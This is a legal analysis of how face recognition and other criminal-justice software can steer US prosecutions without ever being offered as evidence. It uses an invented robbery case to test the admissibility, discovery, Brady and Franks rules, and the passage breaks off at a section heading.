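# Legal oversight of technology that shapes criminal cases without being introduced as evidence

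## How software can decide a criminal case without becoming evidence

Police and prosecutors in the United States use software at almost every stage of a criminal case. Programs compare a stranger's face with millions of stored photographs, pick gunshots out of street noise, read licence plates, draft police reports and sort the contents of seized phones. Prosecutors offer some of these results in court as proof. Many others serve only as investigative leads, which point police to a person or a place. A lead can still decide what happens to someone, because it determines whom the police investigate, and that investigation can result in an arrest, a charge and a guilty plea.

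Nobody has a good count of how often software decides a criminal case without becoming evidence. The FBI alone reported 50 uses of AI in the Justice Department's inventory for 2025, more than double its previous figure, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*. But most criminal cases begin with local police, and Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, describe nationwide data on adoption as limited. From the deployments they could document, they conclude that adoption has outpaced shared standards for evaluating the tools.

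### What counts as evidence

In ordinary speech, evidence is anything that bears on whether something happened, but courts use the word more narrowly, for material that a party offers to prove a fact. Nathan Rouse, in *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), illustrates the narrow sense with John Henry Wigmore's classic treatise, which divides litigation into five stages and places evidence at the third, where the parties try to demonstrate their positions at trial. On this view, a computer result that nobody offers is not evidence at all.

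Relevance rarely keeps software output out of evidence. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in the Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association's *Trial Preparation and Relevance and Hearsay Refresher CLE Materials Packet* (2022), an item is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A program's finding that a suspect's face resembles a robber's would probably meet this low standard, but the prosecution has no obligation to offer it.

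If a party does offer a technical result as evidence, the judge must decide whether to admit it. The party needs a qualified expert, and the judge examines whether the method is reliable (in federal courts, under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision). DNA profiling went through this process quickly. Rouse recounts that the technique came into use in 1987 and that by 1989 a New York court had held a twelve-week hearing on it that produced about 5,000 pages of transcript. A police agency first used face recognition to identify suspects in 2001, but by 2025 Rouse could find only three appellate decisions that dealt with it, and none evaluated whether it works.

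Judges wait until a party offers something as evidence before they review it, for reasons that have little to do with computers. The parties choose what to present, and leads come from many sources, including anonymous tips, hunches and informants. Rouse gives an example from 2001, when a police DNA analyst who had run out of leads drove a mattress pad from a murder investigation to Orlando for a psychic to inspect. Such uses do not lead courts to review the science of clairvoyance, because prosecutors do not try to prove anything with it.

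There is a decent argument for not scrutinising software that only supplies leads. The defence can cross-examine the witnesses who do testify, and a worthless lead does no harm at trial if the evidence found later is sufficient without it. The argument therefore depends largely on whether that evidence is sufficient and whether the case goes to trial.

### From a camera image to an arrest

In an invented case, a man threatens a corner shop clerk with a knife one evening and takes $340 from the till. The camera over the door records his hooded face from above for about two seconds. The police do not know who he is. Their investigation resembles the one that led Detroit police to arrest Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking she did not commit. Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification* describes the use of gas station footage, a face recognition search and a six-person photo lineup in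 her case. The state's procedure in this example follows the federal pattern. Each state has its own rules, similar to the federal ones, though some states do not require a grand jury, according to the Department of Justice's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process*.

The detective saves a still from the footage to use as the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that police submit for comparison. An analyst loads it into a face recognition program, which reduces the face to a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for the photographs in a database. The database may hold mug shots, driver's licence photographs or pictures that a company has scraped from the internet. The program returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, in order. These are only people who look like the probe image, and the program can return a list even if the robber's photograph was never in the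 database. Here the list has twenty faces, and the third belongs to Thomas Hale, whose mug shot dates from an arrest five years ago. The detective picks him because he lives a mile from the shop.

So far the detective and the analyst have made every decision, and no legal standard of suspicion has governed any of them. Rouse observes that police may by default do whatever does not infringe someone's rights, and he cites the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson for the view that current Fourth Amendment doctrine (the constitutional law of searches and seizures) does not restrict this kind of search. No one has tested the tool in a way that bears on Hale's case, either. Warren and colleagues cite government evaluations showing large gains in accuracy over a decade, but an algorithm's score on a set of test images is a poor guide to how well it handled one hooded face seen from above.

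The detective then prepares a photo lineup, placing Hale's picture among five fillers, which are photographs of people the police know to be innocent. The clerk views all six and picks Hale. The lineup report includes the six photographs, the clerk's words and the time, but omits how Hale's picture came to be included. This is the first point at which the record leaves out the search.

Rouse calls this witness-washing. Police use an algorithm, feed its result into a human decision, and then present the outcome as if a person had reached it unaided. The term suggests concealment, and Rouse does describe a strategic choice by the side that offers the testimony. In Hale's case, though, the search could have gone unrecorded simply because a form had no box for it.

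The gap matters because a lineup is a sort of experiment. If the clerk recognises a face, the natural explanation is that he has seen it before. But the search selected Hale because he looks like the man in the footage, so the clerk may be confusing the two men. Rouse calls the resemblance a confounding variable, a hidden factor that could produce the result by itself. A psychic's guess might also send the police to the wrong man, but that man would not normally look like the robber. The defence of untested leads is therefore fairly sound for psychics but weaker for a tool designed to find lookalikes.

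The detective now wants an arrest warrant, and for the first time someone outside the police must make a decision. A judge must find probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest or a search warrant. The judge has to be "neutral and detached", a phrase quoted in the Department of Justice's *Investigation*, but works from an investigator's sworn statement. The detective's short statement says that police identified Hale as a suspect through investigation and that the victim then picked him from a lineup. Both claims are true, but the search has been left out for a second time. The statement relies instead on an eyewitness, whose testimony the Department of Justice classes as direct evidence.

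If the detective had mentioned the search, the judge could have asked about it, but the evidence rules would not have required a hearing on whether it works. Rule 1101(d), in *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*, exempts warrants, grand juries, preliminary hearings, bail and sentencing from all of those rules except the ones on privilege. Police who have probable cause can also arrest someone before going to a judge. A judge then considers probable cause at the initial appearance, after reading the arrest and investigation reports, according to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*. In Hale's case, those reports would also omit the search.

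### Charge, discovery and plea

As long as there is probable cause, the prosecutor alone generally decides whether to prosecute and what to charge. *Preliminary proceedings* cites the Supreme Court's ruling in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978) for this principle. Hale's prosecutor reads a file that goes straight from the robbery to a lineup, and charges him with armed robbery.

In most federal felony cases, a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens then hears the prosecution's case, and at least 12 of them must find probable cause. Only prosecutors present evidence there, and neither the accused nor the accused's lawyer attends, according to U.S. Courts. If there is no indictment, a judge holds a preliminary hearing on the same standard unless the defendant waives it. A defence lawyer can ask questions at that hearing but has no reason to ask about a search that none of the papers mention. This is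 the third point at which the search is missing, and the prosecutor may not know about it either. Hale might also get a detention hearing, where both sides can cross-examine witnesses. That hearing concerns whether he would flee or endanger anyone, so the origin of the lineup is unlikely to come up.

Discovery, which lawyers in England and Wales call disclosure, is the process by which the prosecution gives the defence material before trial. In US federal cases, Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure entitles a defendant to several kinds of material on request. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *A Summary of Responses to a National Survey of Rule 16* (2011), these include documents that are material to preparing the defence or that the government intends to use at trial, and reports of tests that are material to the defence. Prosecutors also have a constitutional duty,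 known as the Brady duty, to disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment.

The candidate list could be the most useful document in the case for Hale. It names nineteen other people who resemble the robber, and the program ranked two of them above Hale. Rouse argues that anyone on such a list can claim in their defence that a lookalike committed the crime. Federal policy offers some support for disclosing the list. The Department of Justice (2010) told its prosecutors to seek information favourable to the defence from everyone on the prosecution team, including police. An older version of the department's manual for federal prosecutors also required them to disclose information that casts substantial doubt on the accuracy of evidence they rely on, including witness testimony.

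Those instructions bind federal prosecutors, but Hale's prosecutor works for the state. Even a prosecutor who chose to follow them would have to learn of the search from the detective, who regards it as only a lead and may not mention it. Hale's lawyer cannot make a specific request for a document she has never heard of. The discovery file does not include the list, which is the fourth omission. Again nobody has examined the software, although this is the one stage before trial meant to let the defence do so.

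Hale may not get that far. Three weeks after the arrest, the prosecutor offers him two years if he pleads guilty to a lesser charge. He faces up to twelve if a jury convicts him of armed robbery. A guilty plea, often made in return for a lesser charge or sentence, ends the case without a trial. Roughly nine in ten federal cases end this way, according to U.S. Courts figures. The FBI's *A Brief Description of the Federal Criminal Justice Process* explains that a defendant who has already struck a bargain may plead guilty at the arraignment, the hearing at which the court formally presents the charges, and it places discovery after that hearing. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Justice Process*, a guide to environmental prosecutions, also puts plea agreements before discovery. The order in these guides is not a rule of law, but a defendant can have to answer an offer before the defence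 has seen the file.

Fritsch (2025), in *Law Enforcement Use of AI*, a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, notes that information police gather and prepare may influence how prosecutors review charges and whether an accused person pleads guilty, and treats AI as another source of such effects. In Hale's case the effect comes through the clerk's evidence. His lawyer tells him that juries believe eyewitnesses, and he accepts the offer of two years. At the plea hearing the judge must be satisfied that the plea is voluntary and legally appropriate, but that inquiry does not extend to the error rate of a program that appears in none of the papers. The statement of facts that Hale admits to covers the knife, the till and the money but omits the search, which has now been left out five times and will not come up again.

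If he had refused, the case would have gone to trial, where a jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than probable cause, and the evidence rules finally apply in full. The prosecutor would call the clerk, who would identify Hale. Nobody would offer the candidate list as evidence, so the judge would have no reason to examine the program that produced it. Something similar happened in *Lynch v. State*, a Florida drug case in which a detective testified that he had obtained the defendant's name "through investigation", when police had run a face recognition search. Florida, unusually, allows defendants to question witnesses under oath before trial, and the defence knew about the search because an analyst had described it during that questioning. A defendant can also ask a judge before trial to suppress a lineup as unfairly suggestive, but the defence can't argue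 that a search made the lineup suggestive unless it knows the search took place.

### Four routes into a case

Face recognition is the best-documented example, and the other tools do not all stay out of evidence in the same way. For legal oversight, the important distinction is how a tool's output affects the case, but existing classifications sort tools by what they do. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's summary, *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice*, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) covers identification and surveillance, forensic analysis, predictive policing and risk assessment. Warren and colleagues use five functional categories and group face recognition with DNA matching because both identify people from their bodies. Legal oversight should treat these two separately, because a DNA result usually reaches the defence as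 a laboratory report, while a face search can go unmentioned when a witness's identification is presented in its place.

Some software identifies suspects. Face recognition does this directly. Licence plate readers do it indirectly, by photographing plates, converting them to text and checking them against a list, so that police stop a car and whoever is in it. The digital-rights group EFF links both technologies to wrongful arrests. Rouse gives another example, the "heat lists" on which some police forces rank people by their supposed likelihood of committing crimes. Prosecutors can pursue people on these lists more aggressively without explaining why, because the law treats that choice as discretion.

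Other tools direct police to particular places. Gunshot detection systems such as ShotSpotter place microphones around a neighbourhood, classify loud noises and estimate where a shot came from. Patrol prediction software marks blocks where it forecasts crime. If an officer goes to the marked corner, stops a man and finds a pistol in his jacket, the pistol becomes the evidence. Police reports frequently describe a response to a gunshot alert simply as a response to gunfire in the area, Rouse writes, and no officer has to explain in an arrest report why a patrol was on a given street. These cases differ from Hale's because the pistol is real even if the alert was false. Omitting the alert matters to the legality of the stop, because a judge deciding whether the officer had grounds for it needs to know what the officer was relying on.

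A third group of tools writes or sorts documents. In an AI-drafted police report, a language model writes the first draft, usually from body-camera audio, and an officer edits it. Prosecutors read such reports when they decide on charges, and judges read them at the initial appearance, so a mistake in the draft can reach both under the officer's name. Sorting is harder to see. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, note that AI can search records and evidence much faster than people can and find patterns they would miss. If a program ranks 40,000 messages from a seized phone and an investigator reads the top 300, the prosecutor will offer perhaps a dozen of them as evidence, and the ranking itself will never come up. A message that would have cleared the defendant may be ranked 9,000th, and neither side will have read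 it.

Forensic software takes the last route, which requires no concealment. A laboratory runs a mixed DNA sample through a program such as STRmix and reports a strong match, and the prosecution gives the report to the defence. At trial, the prosecutor would have to offer the result as evidence and the judge could examine the method, but the defendant reads the report and pleads guilty, so that examination never happens. Moore and colleagues write that many face recognition and DNA products have had no independent validation, and that some DNA systems had been used in thousands of cases before outsiders studied them and found important flaws. Their paper is an opinion piece by computer scientists who want more transparency, but the sequence they describe is what one would expect where most cases end before any hearing. A disclosure rule alone would change little on this route, because the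 defence already has the result but lacks a test of the method before the plea.

Admissibility rules apply when a party offers an item to the court, and in Hale's case no party offered the software's output. Which rules apply to software outputs that no party offers at trial, and what triggers them? If a legislature wanted a rule to apply to the search on the day the analyst ran it, which tools would the rule have to cover, what event would have to trigger it, and what would the police have to record?

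## What the rules on admissibility and disclosure say

No single US rule covers software in criminal cases. Whether any law applied to the search that led police to Thomas Hale depends on the wording of several older rules, written mostly with expert witnesses, laboratory reports and informants in mind. A different event triggers each rule. The rules on admissibility do not apply to a lead. The rules on disclosure and warrants can, but most of them take effect only if a lawyer for either side knows the lead exists.

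### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder case in which the defence wanted an expert to testify about a blood pressure test for lying, a precursor of the polygraph. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony, holding that a scientific technique must first have gained "general acceptance" in its field. New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania still use versions of the *Frye* test.

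Federal courts stopped using general acceptance as the sole test in 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a civil suit over a drug for morning sickness. Under *Daubert*, the judge examines the method directly and may consider whether it has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards governing its use, and whether it is generally accepted. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, the party calling an expert must show that each of four things is more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on enough facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. The last requirement would matter a good deal for a face search on an image as poor as the one in Hale's case.

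Judges apply these tests to AI when an expert relies on it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, gives two examples in its May 2026 agenda book. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall the prompt or explain how Copilot worked. The court ran its own prompt repeatedly, got a different figure each time, and found the expert's calculation untrustworthy. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal court in Delaware rejected an expert's use of two patent-scoring tools, partly because he could not explain how one of them computed its scores.

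In both cases a party had offered an expert witness. Rule 702 covers what a qualified witness "may testify" to, so a judge has no reason to apply it until someone proposes to call one. Hale's prosecutor plans to call a shop clerk, who will not give an opinion about face recognition or any other technique.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 leaves a gap even at trial. A party might skip the expert and offer a program's output on its own, or through a witness who ran the program without understanding it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman 2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, writes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when, for example, a witness merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. The committee began studying AI in 2023 and eventually drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap.

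The first draft would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports that the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting panels, agreed in June after the panel's leaders said they wanted to hear from people in the technology industry. The comment period opened on August 15, 2025 and closed six months later.

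The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, many of them critical. Above the Law noted that class action plaintiffs' lawyers and in-house corporate counsel, who usually disagree, had objected to the same thing. The most common complaint was that the term "machine-generated" covered too much. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

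Other commenters thought the rule unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). A few said the committee should wait until a problem appeared. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that one already had, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also backed the rule, arguing that parties could otherwise use AI to get around the safeguards for human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

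The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free-market causes, argued that the rule would make things worse by encouraging parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial. Roth answered that parties can already offer AI output without an expert, so a rule with conditions would restrict them more than no rule does. That seems right based on the wording of Rule 702, but a rule that spelled out how to offer AI output without an expert might still lead more parties to try.

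Some critics wanted separate standards for machines. In a statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one critic objected to making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, thought separate standards would produce an odd result, since the same program would face one standard when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did.

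The committee rewrote the draft in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but lets a judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. It also requires the party to give notice before trial. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to present this version to technical experts in the autumn instead of sending it out for comment. Proskauer's timeline attributes a decision to the Standing Committee at its June 3–4 meeting, but Furman's report to that meeting listed Rule 707 as an information item, so it was the drafting committee that chose not to advance the rule.

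The autumn meeting, which LexVisio dates to October 15, was to consider whether the rule was needed at all. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that campaigns on civil procedure, proposed that it also discuss whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The meeting does not seem to have saved the rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. This is not a formal withdrawal, but Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and the redraft would need another round of public comment first.

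### Why Rule 707 would not have covered leads

If the redraft had become law before the robbery, Hale's search would almost certainly have involved artificial intelligence as the draft defines it, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. But the draft would not have covered the candidate list, because nobody offers the list as evidence. The draft applies only to evidence "offered without an expert witness", and its title limits it to evidence presented at trial.

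If Hale's lawyer somehow learned of the search, she might argue that the clerk's identification is itself a product of artificial intelligence, because the program chose whose photograph he would see. But the draft also requires the evidence to be of a kind that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A clerk who describes a face he saw is an ordinary witness, and Rule 702 has never applied to such witnesses. The notice clause would not help Hale either, because it covers only evidence that a party intends to offer. And because of the exemptions in Rule 1101(d), Rule 707 would have had no effect at the stages where the search had the most influence.

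This is a pity, because the note attached to the redraft lists most of what a defence lawyer would want to know about a face search. Judges would consider whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had validated the system in similar conditions, which records it keeps or deletes, and whether independent evaluators could access it. A prosecutor could avoid all these questions by using the result only as a lead. If anything, a strict Rule 707 would give prosecutors another reason to do so.

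The draft rule might also hinder the defence, because it binds whichever party offers the output. If Hale's lawyer wanted to show the jury that the program had ranked two other men above him, the prosecutor could demand that she first prove the program reliable. She could reply that she was offering the list only to show whom the police had failed to investigate, whether or not the ranking was accurate. A judge might accept that, but it would be strange if the rule were first applied to this search against the defendant.

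### Rule 16 and what the defence can request

Discovery rules do not all depend on what the prosecution plans to offer. Rule 16(a)(1)(E) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a defendant inspect documents, data, photographs and objects in the government's possession, custody or control, if the defendant asks and any one of three grounds applies:

- the item is material to preparing the defence;
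- the government intends to use it in its case-in-chief, the evidence it presents before the defence responds;
- the item came from the defendant or belongs to the defendant.

Hale's candidate list does not qualify under the second ground because the prosecution does not plan to use it as evidence, which is also why Rule 702 does not apply. The third ground might cover a phone that police had seized from Hale, but the list came from a police computer. That leaves the first ground, which does not depend on whether the prosecution will use the item.

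The Supreme Court narrowed that ground in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles believed that prosecutors had singled them out because they were Black, and sought records of how the office had treated others. The Court held that "defense" in Rule 16 means a response to the government's case-in-chief, which does not include a claim that the prosecution is improper for reasons unrelated to guilt.

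How *Armstrong* affects a software lead therefore depends on why the defence wants it. If Hale's lawyer argues that the search produced a lookalike, which weakens the clerk's identification, she is answering the case-in-chief, and her request should qualify. A man whom a "heat list" had marked for aggressive prosecution would have a much harder time obtaining the material, because he is challenging his selection. Someone stopped after a gunshot alert falls in between, because he wants the alert to challenge the stop. The federal appeals court for the western states held in *United States v. Soto-Zuniga* (2016) that Rule 16 covers material bearing on whether a search was constitutional, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

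Rule 16(a)(2) is another obstacle because it generally protects from disclosure reports and other internal documents that government agents make while investigating a case. A prosecutor could say that the analyst's write-up of the face search is such a document. The defence might answer that the underlying list is data, or that the search was a "scientific test" under Rule 16(a)(1)(F), which the protection does not cover. Either argument could succeed, but a defence lawyer can make them only if they know that there was a search.

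The sanctions for failing to disclose are also a poor fit. A judge can order disclosure, postpone the trial, bar the government from introducing what it failed to disclose, or make another just order. But barring a candidate list does not punish a prosecutor who never meant to introduce it.

### The Brady duty

The constitutional duty, by contrast, arises when the state has favourable evidence, whether or not anybody asks for it. The duty comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which prosecutors had withheld a statement where John Brady's companion admitted to the actual killing. Later decisions divided the duty into three elements, which the Supreme Court set out in *Strickler v. Greene* (1999). The evidence must favour the accused, either by pointing away from guilt or by damaging a prosecution witness's credibility. The state must have suppressed it, deliberately or by accident. And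 it must be material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result.

The first two elements look promising for Hale. The list gives his lawyer other possible robbers and a reason to doubt the clerk. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), a prosecutor must also learn of favourable evidence that the police hold, so the detective's failure to mention the search does not excuse the prosecutor.

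Materiality is harder because the prosecutor must predict what a court usually decides only after a conviction, when it can compare the missing item with the whole trial record. A prosecutor who finds the clerk convincing can sincerely conclude that a list of lookalikes would not matter. A court could well disagree if the clerk is the only real witness, but probably would not if police also found the shop's till drawer in Hale's flat.

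*Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995) creates a special difficulty for undisclosed leads. Prosecutors in Washington State had not disclosed that a witness's polygraph results suggested deception. State law made those results inadmissible, so the Supreme Court said they were not "evidence" at all for disclosure purposes. On the facts of that case, the Court dismissed as speculation the defence's argument that the results might have led it to something useful. A prosecutor could likewise argue that the list produced by a face search is not evidence, because no court has established the search's reliability, and so need not be disclosed. The better reply is probably that the list is relevant to how the lineup came about, which the jury can weigh without trusting the program.

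The usual remedy is a new trial, which is of little use to a defendant who never had a trial and never learned of the evidence. Under *United States v. Ruiz*, prosecutors do not have to disclose impeachment material before a plea agreement.

### New York's automatic discovery

States can require more disclosure than the Constitution or the federal rules do. Article 245 of New York's Criminal Procedure Law, in force since 2020, requires prosecutors to disclose all items and information that "relate to the subject matter of the case" without waiting for a request. New Jersey's discovery rule, at issue in *State v. Miles*, is also broader than the federal one.

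Most of the New York statute's long list is about ordinary police material, but several items fit software leads well. One covers records and data concerning scientific tests, experiments or "comparisons". Another covers information that tends to undermine the evidence identifying the defendant as the perpetrator, or that could support a motion to suppress. The prosecution must hand over this second kind of information even if nobody has written it down or the prosecutor does not believe it. No one has to show that it would have changed the verdict.

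The statute also treats anything held by state and local police as if the prosecutor held it, so Hale's detective could not keep the list out of discovery just by leaving it in his own file. A prosecutor who makes a plea offer must generally give the defence the material at least seven days before the offer expires, or at least three days before for a felony plea made before indictment.

New York enforces this through its speedy-trial law. A prosecutor must certify compliance before the court will treat the prosecution as ready for trial. If the certificate is defective, the time allowed can run out and the case can be dismissed. Judges can also impose lesser sanctions in proportion to the harm. Amendments in 2025 softened these rules by having courts judge a prosecutor's efforts as a whole instead of item by item. A prosecutor who asked the police for everything and never heard about the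 face search may therefore have a reasonable excuse.

Even this statute has limits. Prosecutors may be unable to obtain source code and test results that only a vendor holds. The duty to disclose also begins only with a criminal case, so a person whom police stop after a false alert and then release receives no disclosure.

### Franks and what a warrant affidavit leaves out

*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) lets a defendant challenge the sworn statement behind a warrant. Jerome Franks was accused of rape, and the affidavit for a search of his home stated that officers had spoken to two of his colleagues about the clothes he usually wore. The defence said the officers had never spoken to them.

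The Supreme Court held that a defendant gets a hearing after making a "substantial preliminary showing" that an officer included a false statement in the warrant affidavit knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. The defendant must identify the false passage and offer proof. If the claim succeeds at the hearing, the judge strikes out the false statement. If the rest of the affidavit does not establish probable cause, the court voids the warrant and excludes what the police obtained through it.

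Hale's detective left something out but wrote nothing false, so Hale would need to rely on lower court decisions that have since extended *Franks* to omissions. In *United States v. Stanert* (1985), a federal appeals court reasoned that an officer who reports "less than the total story" can manipulate the inferences a judge will draw. To review an omission, the judge adds the missing fact to the affidavit and asks whether it still shows probable cause.

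Other courts have applied this idea cautiously. In *United States v. Colkley* (1990), a bank robbery case, an agent's affidavit left out that eyewitnesses had failed to pick the suspect from a set of photographs. The appeals court still ruled against the defence. Every affidavit omits something, and the court stressed that an officer who means to omit a fact does not necessarily mean to mislead.

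The corrected affidavit in Hale's case would state that a program returned twenty faces for a poor image, that Hale's was third, and that the clerk then picked him from a lineup. Many judges would still find probable cause because the eyewitness identification remains. That conclusion assumes the clerk's choice keeps its full weight, but a careful judge would give it less after learning how Hale's picture got into the lineup. In the Ohio case *State v. Tolbert*, a real affidavit omitted a face recognition search.

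Even a successful *Franks* challenge might not help Hale much. The clerk picked him before the arrest, so the identification did not come from the warrant, and suppressing the fruits of the warrant would not exclude it. *Franks* helps more when police use the warrant to search a home and find a weapon. It does not apply to an arrest without a warrant, where the defence must challenge probable cause directly.

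The rules compare as follows for an output that the prosecution has neither offered nor disclosed.

| Rule | Trigger | Does it reach an undisclosed lead? | Who must act first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frye, Daubert and Rule 702 | A party offers expert testimony | No | Usually the opposing party, by objecting | Exclusion of the testimony |
| Proposed Rule 707 (2026 redraft, not in force) | A party offers AI output at trial without an expert | No | The party offering the output, by giving notice | Exclusion of the output |
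| Rule 16(a)(1)(E) | The defence makes a request and one of the three grounds applies | Sometimes, if it helps answer the government's case and is not a protected internal document | The defence | Disclosure order, postponement, exclusion or another just order |
| Brady duty | The state holds favourable, material evidence | Yes, if it meets both conditions | The prosecution | Usually a new trial |
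| New York Article 245 | A criminal case begins | Yes, if it relates to the subject matter | The prosecution | Sanctions in proportion to the harm; sometimes dismissal on speedy-trial grounds |
| Franks and its extension | A warrant affidavit contains a deliberate or reckless falsehood or omission | Only if the corrected affidavit would lack probable cause | The defence | Exclusion of what the warrant produced |

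### Whether disclosing the other evidence is enough

A prosecutor could see nothing wrong in this table. Hale's conviction would rest on the clerk, not the program, and the defence can have everything about the clerk, including his description of the robber, the six photographs and the words he used when he chose. If the case is weak, the defence can find the weakness in that material.

Federal law does not guarantee defendants full disclosure before trial. Under the Jencks Act, the government does not have to hand over a prosecution witness's earlier statements until that witness has testified at trial. Many prosecutors provide them sooner, but the Act gives a defendant considering a plea offer no right to them.

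The origin of a lead can also matter in law. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the government's privilege to conceal an informant's identity must give way when that identity is relevant and helpful to the defence. The informant in that case had taken part in the drug deal, and courts usually protect the identity of someone who only supplied a tip. But they still ask whether knowing the source would help the defence, and it is reasonable to ask the same about software.

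For Hale the answer is yes, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the clerk would pick the real robber from a lineup half the time. If police had put an innocent man in the lineup for reasons unrelated to his looks, the clerk might pick him 5% of the time. A pick would then be ten times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. But if police chose the innocent man because a program found that he resembled the robber, the clerk might pick him 25% of the time, and the ratio would drop to two. Someone who thought guilt and innocence equally likely before the lineup should be about 91% sure of guilt after the first kind of pick, but only 67% sure after the second. The lineup report would look the same in both cases, so the defence could not tell from it that the ratio was two rather than ten.

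The defence can, however, examine physical evidence, such as a pistol that an officer finds after a gunshot alert, so the prosecutor's argument is strong on the question of guilt. The argument fails on the legality of the stop, because the alert may have been most of what the officer had to justify it.

The argument is weakest for software that sorts evidence. If prosecutors disclose only a dozen messages from a seized phone, the defence can check that each is genuine but cannot search the rest for one that would clear the defendant. With a copy of the whole phone, defence lawyers might find such a message, though knowing how the program had ranked the undisclosed messages would help. Without that copy, the existing rules depend on a prosecutor recognising a favourable message that perhaps nobody on the prosecution's side has read.

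## What courts have held when the software stayed out of the trial

A few courts have decided whether a defendant can find out about a software lead that the prosecution does not plan to mention at trial. Almost all of these cases involve face recognition. In 2017 and 2018, appeals courts in Maryland and Florida ruled against the defendants. Since 2023, appeals courts in New Jersey have ordered disclosure, and one in Maryland has overturned a conviction because disclosure came too late. Judges have grown more doubtful of the technology, but the defendants also sought disclosure at different stages of their cases and under different rules, which probably explains at least as much of the change.

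### Geiger and the irrelevance of reliability

In June 2015, a man calling himself Brian Johnson used a stolen credit card number to buy four tyres from a shop in Waldorf, Maryland. He had no card with him, so he showed a North Carolina driver's licence. The saleswoman photographed the licence, which was fake but had a real person's photo on it. A detective gave the picture to a crime analyst for a face recognition search, and then obtained Lamont Geiger's Maryland driver's licence.

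A judge tried Geiger without a jury. The saleswoman identified him and said she was 99% certain, and the judge compared the two licence photographs and decided that they showed the same man. When the detective began to describe what the analyst had done, Geiger's lawyer objected and the prosecutor dropped the subject. The lawyer then complained that these programs return several faces and that the defence did not know who the others were. The prosecutor replied that how police had found their suspect was irrelevant, and the judge agreed.

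The appeals court upheld the conviction. In *Geiger v. State*, Moylan (2017) wrote that the reliability of the computer's identification "does not matter" because the identification was not evidence and only put the investigator on the right track. Moylan added that a suspect would not go free even if police had found him by reading the entrails of birds. The opinion relied on a series of Supreme Court decisions starting with *Ker v. Illinois* (1886), which upheld the conviction of a man kidnapped in Peru to stand trial in Chicago.

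Those decisions determine whether a court may try someone, but they have little bearing on how strong the case against him is. Kidnapping a defendant to bring him to trial does not change how closely he resembles the thief. Moylan wrote that Geiger's Maryland licence "spoke for itself", but police had obtained it because a program found its photograph similar to the one on the fake licence, so any judge comparing the two photographs would expect to see a resemblance.

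*Geiger* also decided less than its best-known sentence suggests, although Rouse treats that sentence as the holding. The appeal was about hearsay. Geiger's lawyer had protested about the missing faces during the trial, but the appeals court did not have to decide whether the defence could have obtained them through discovery.

### Lynch and the three steps of witness-washing

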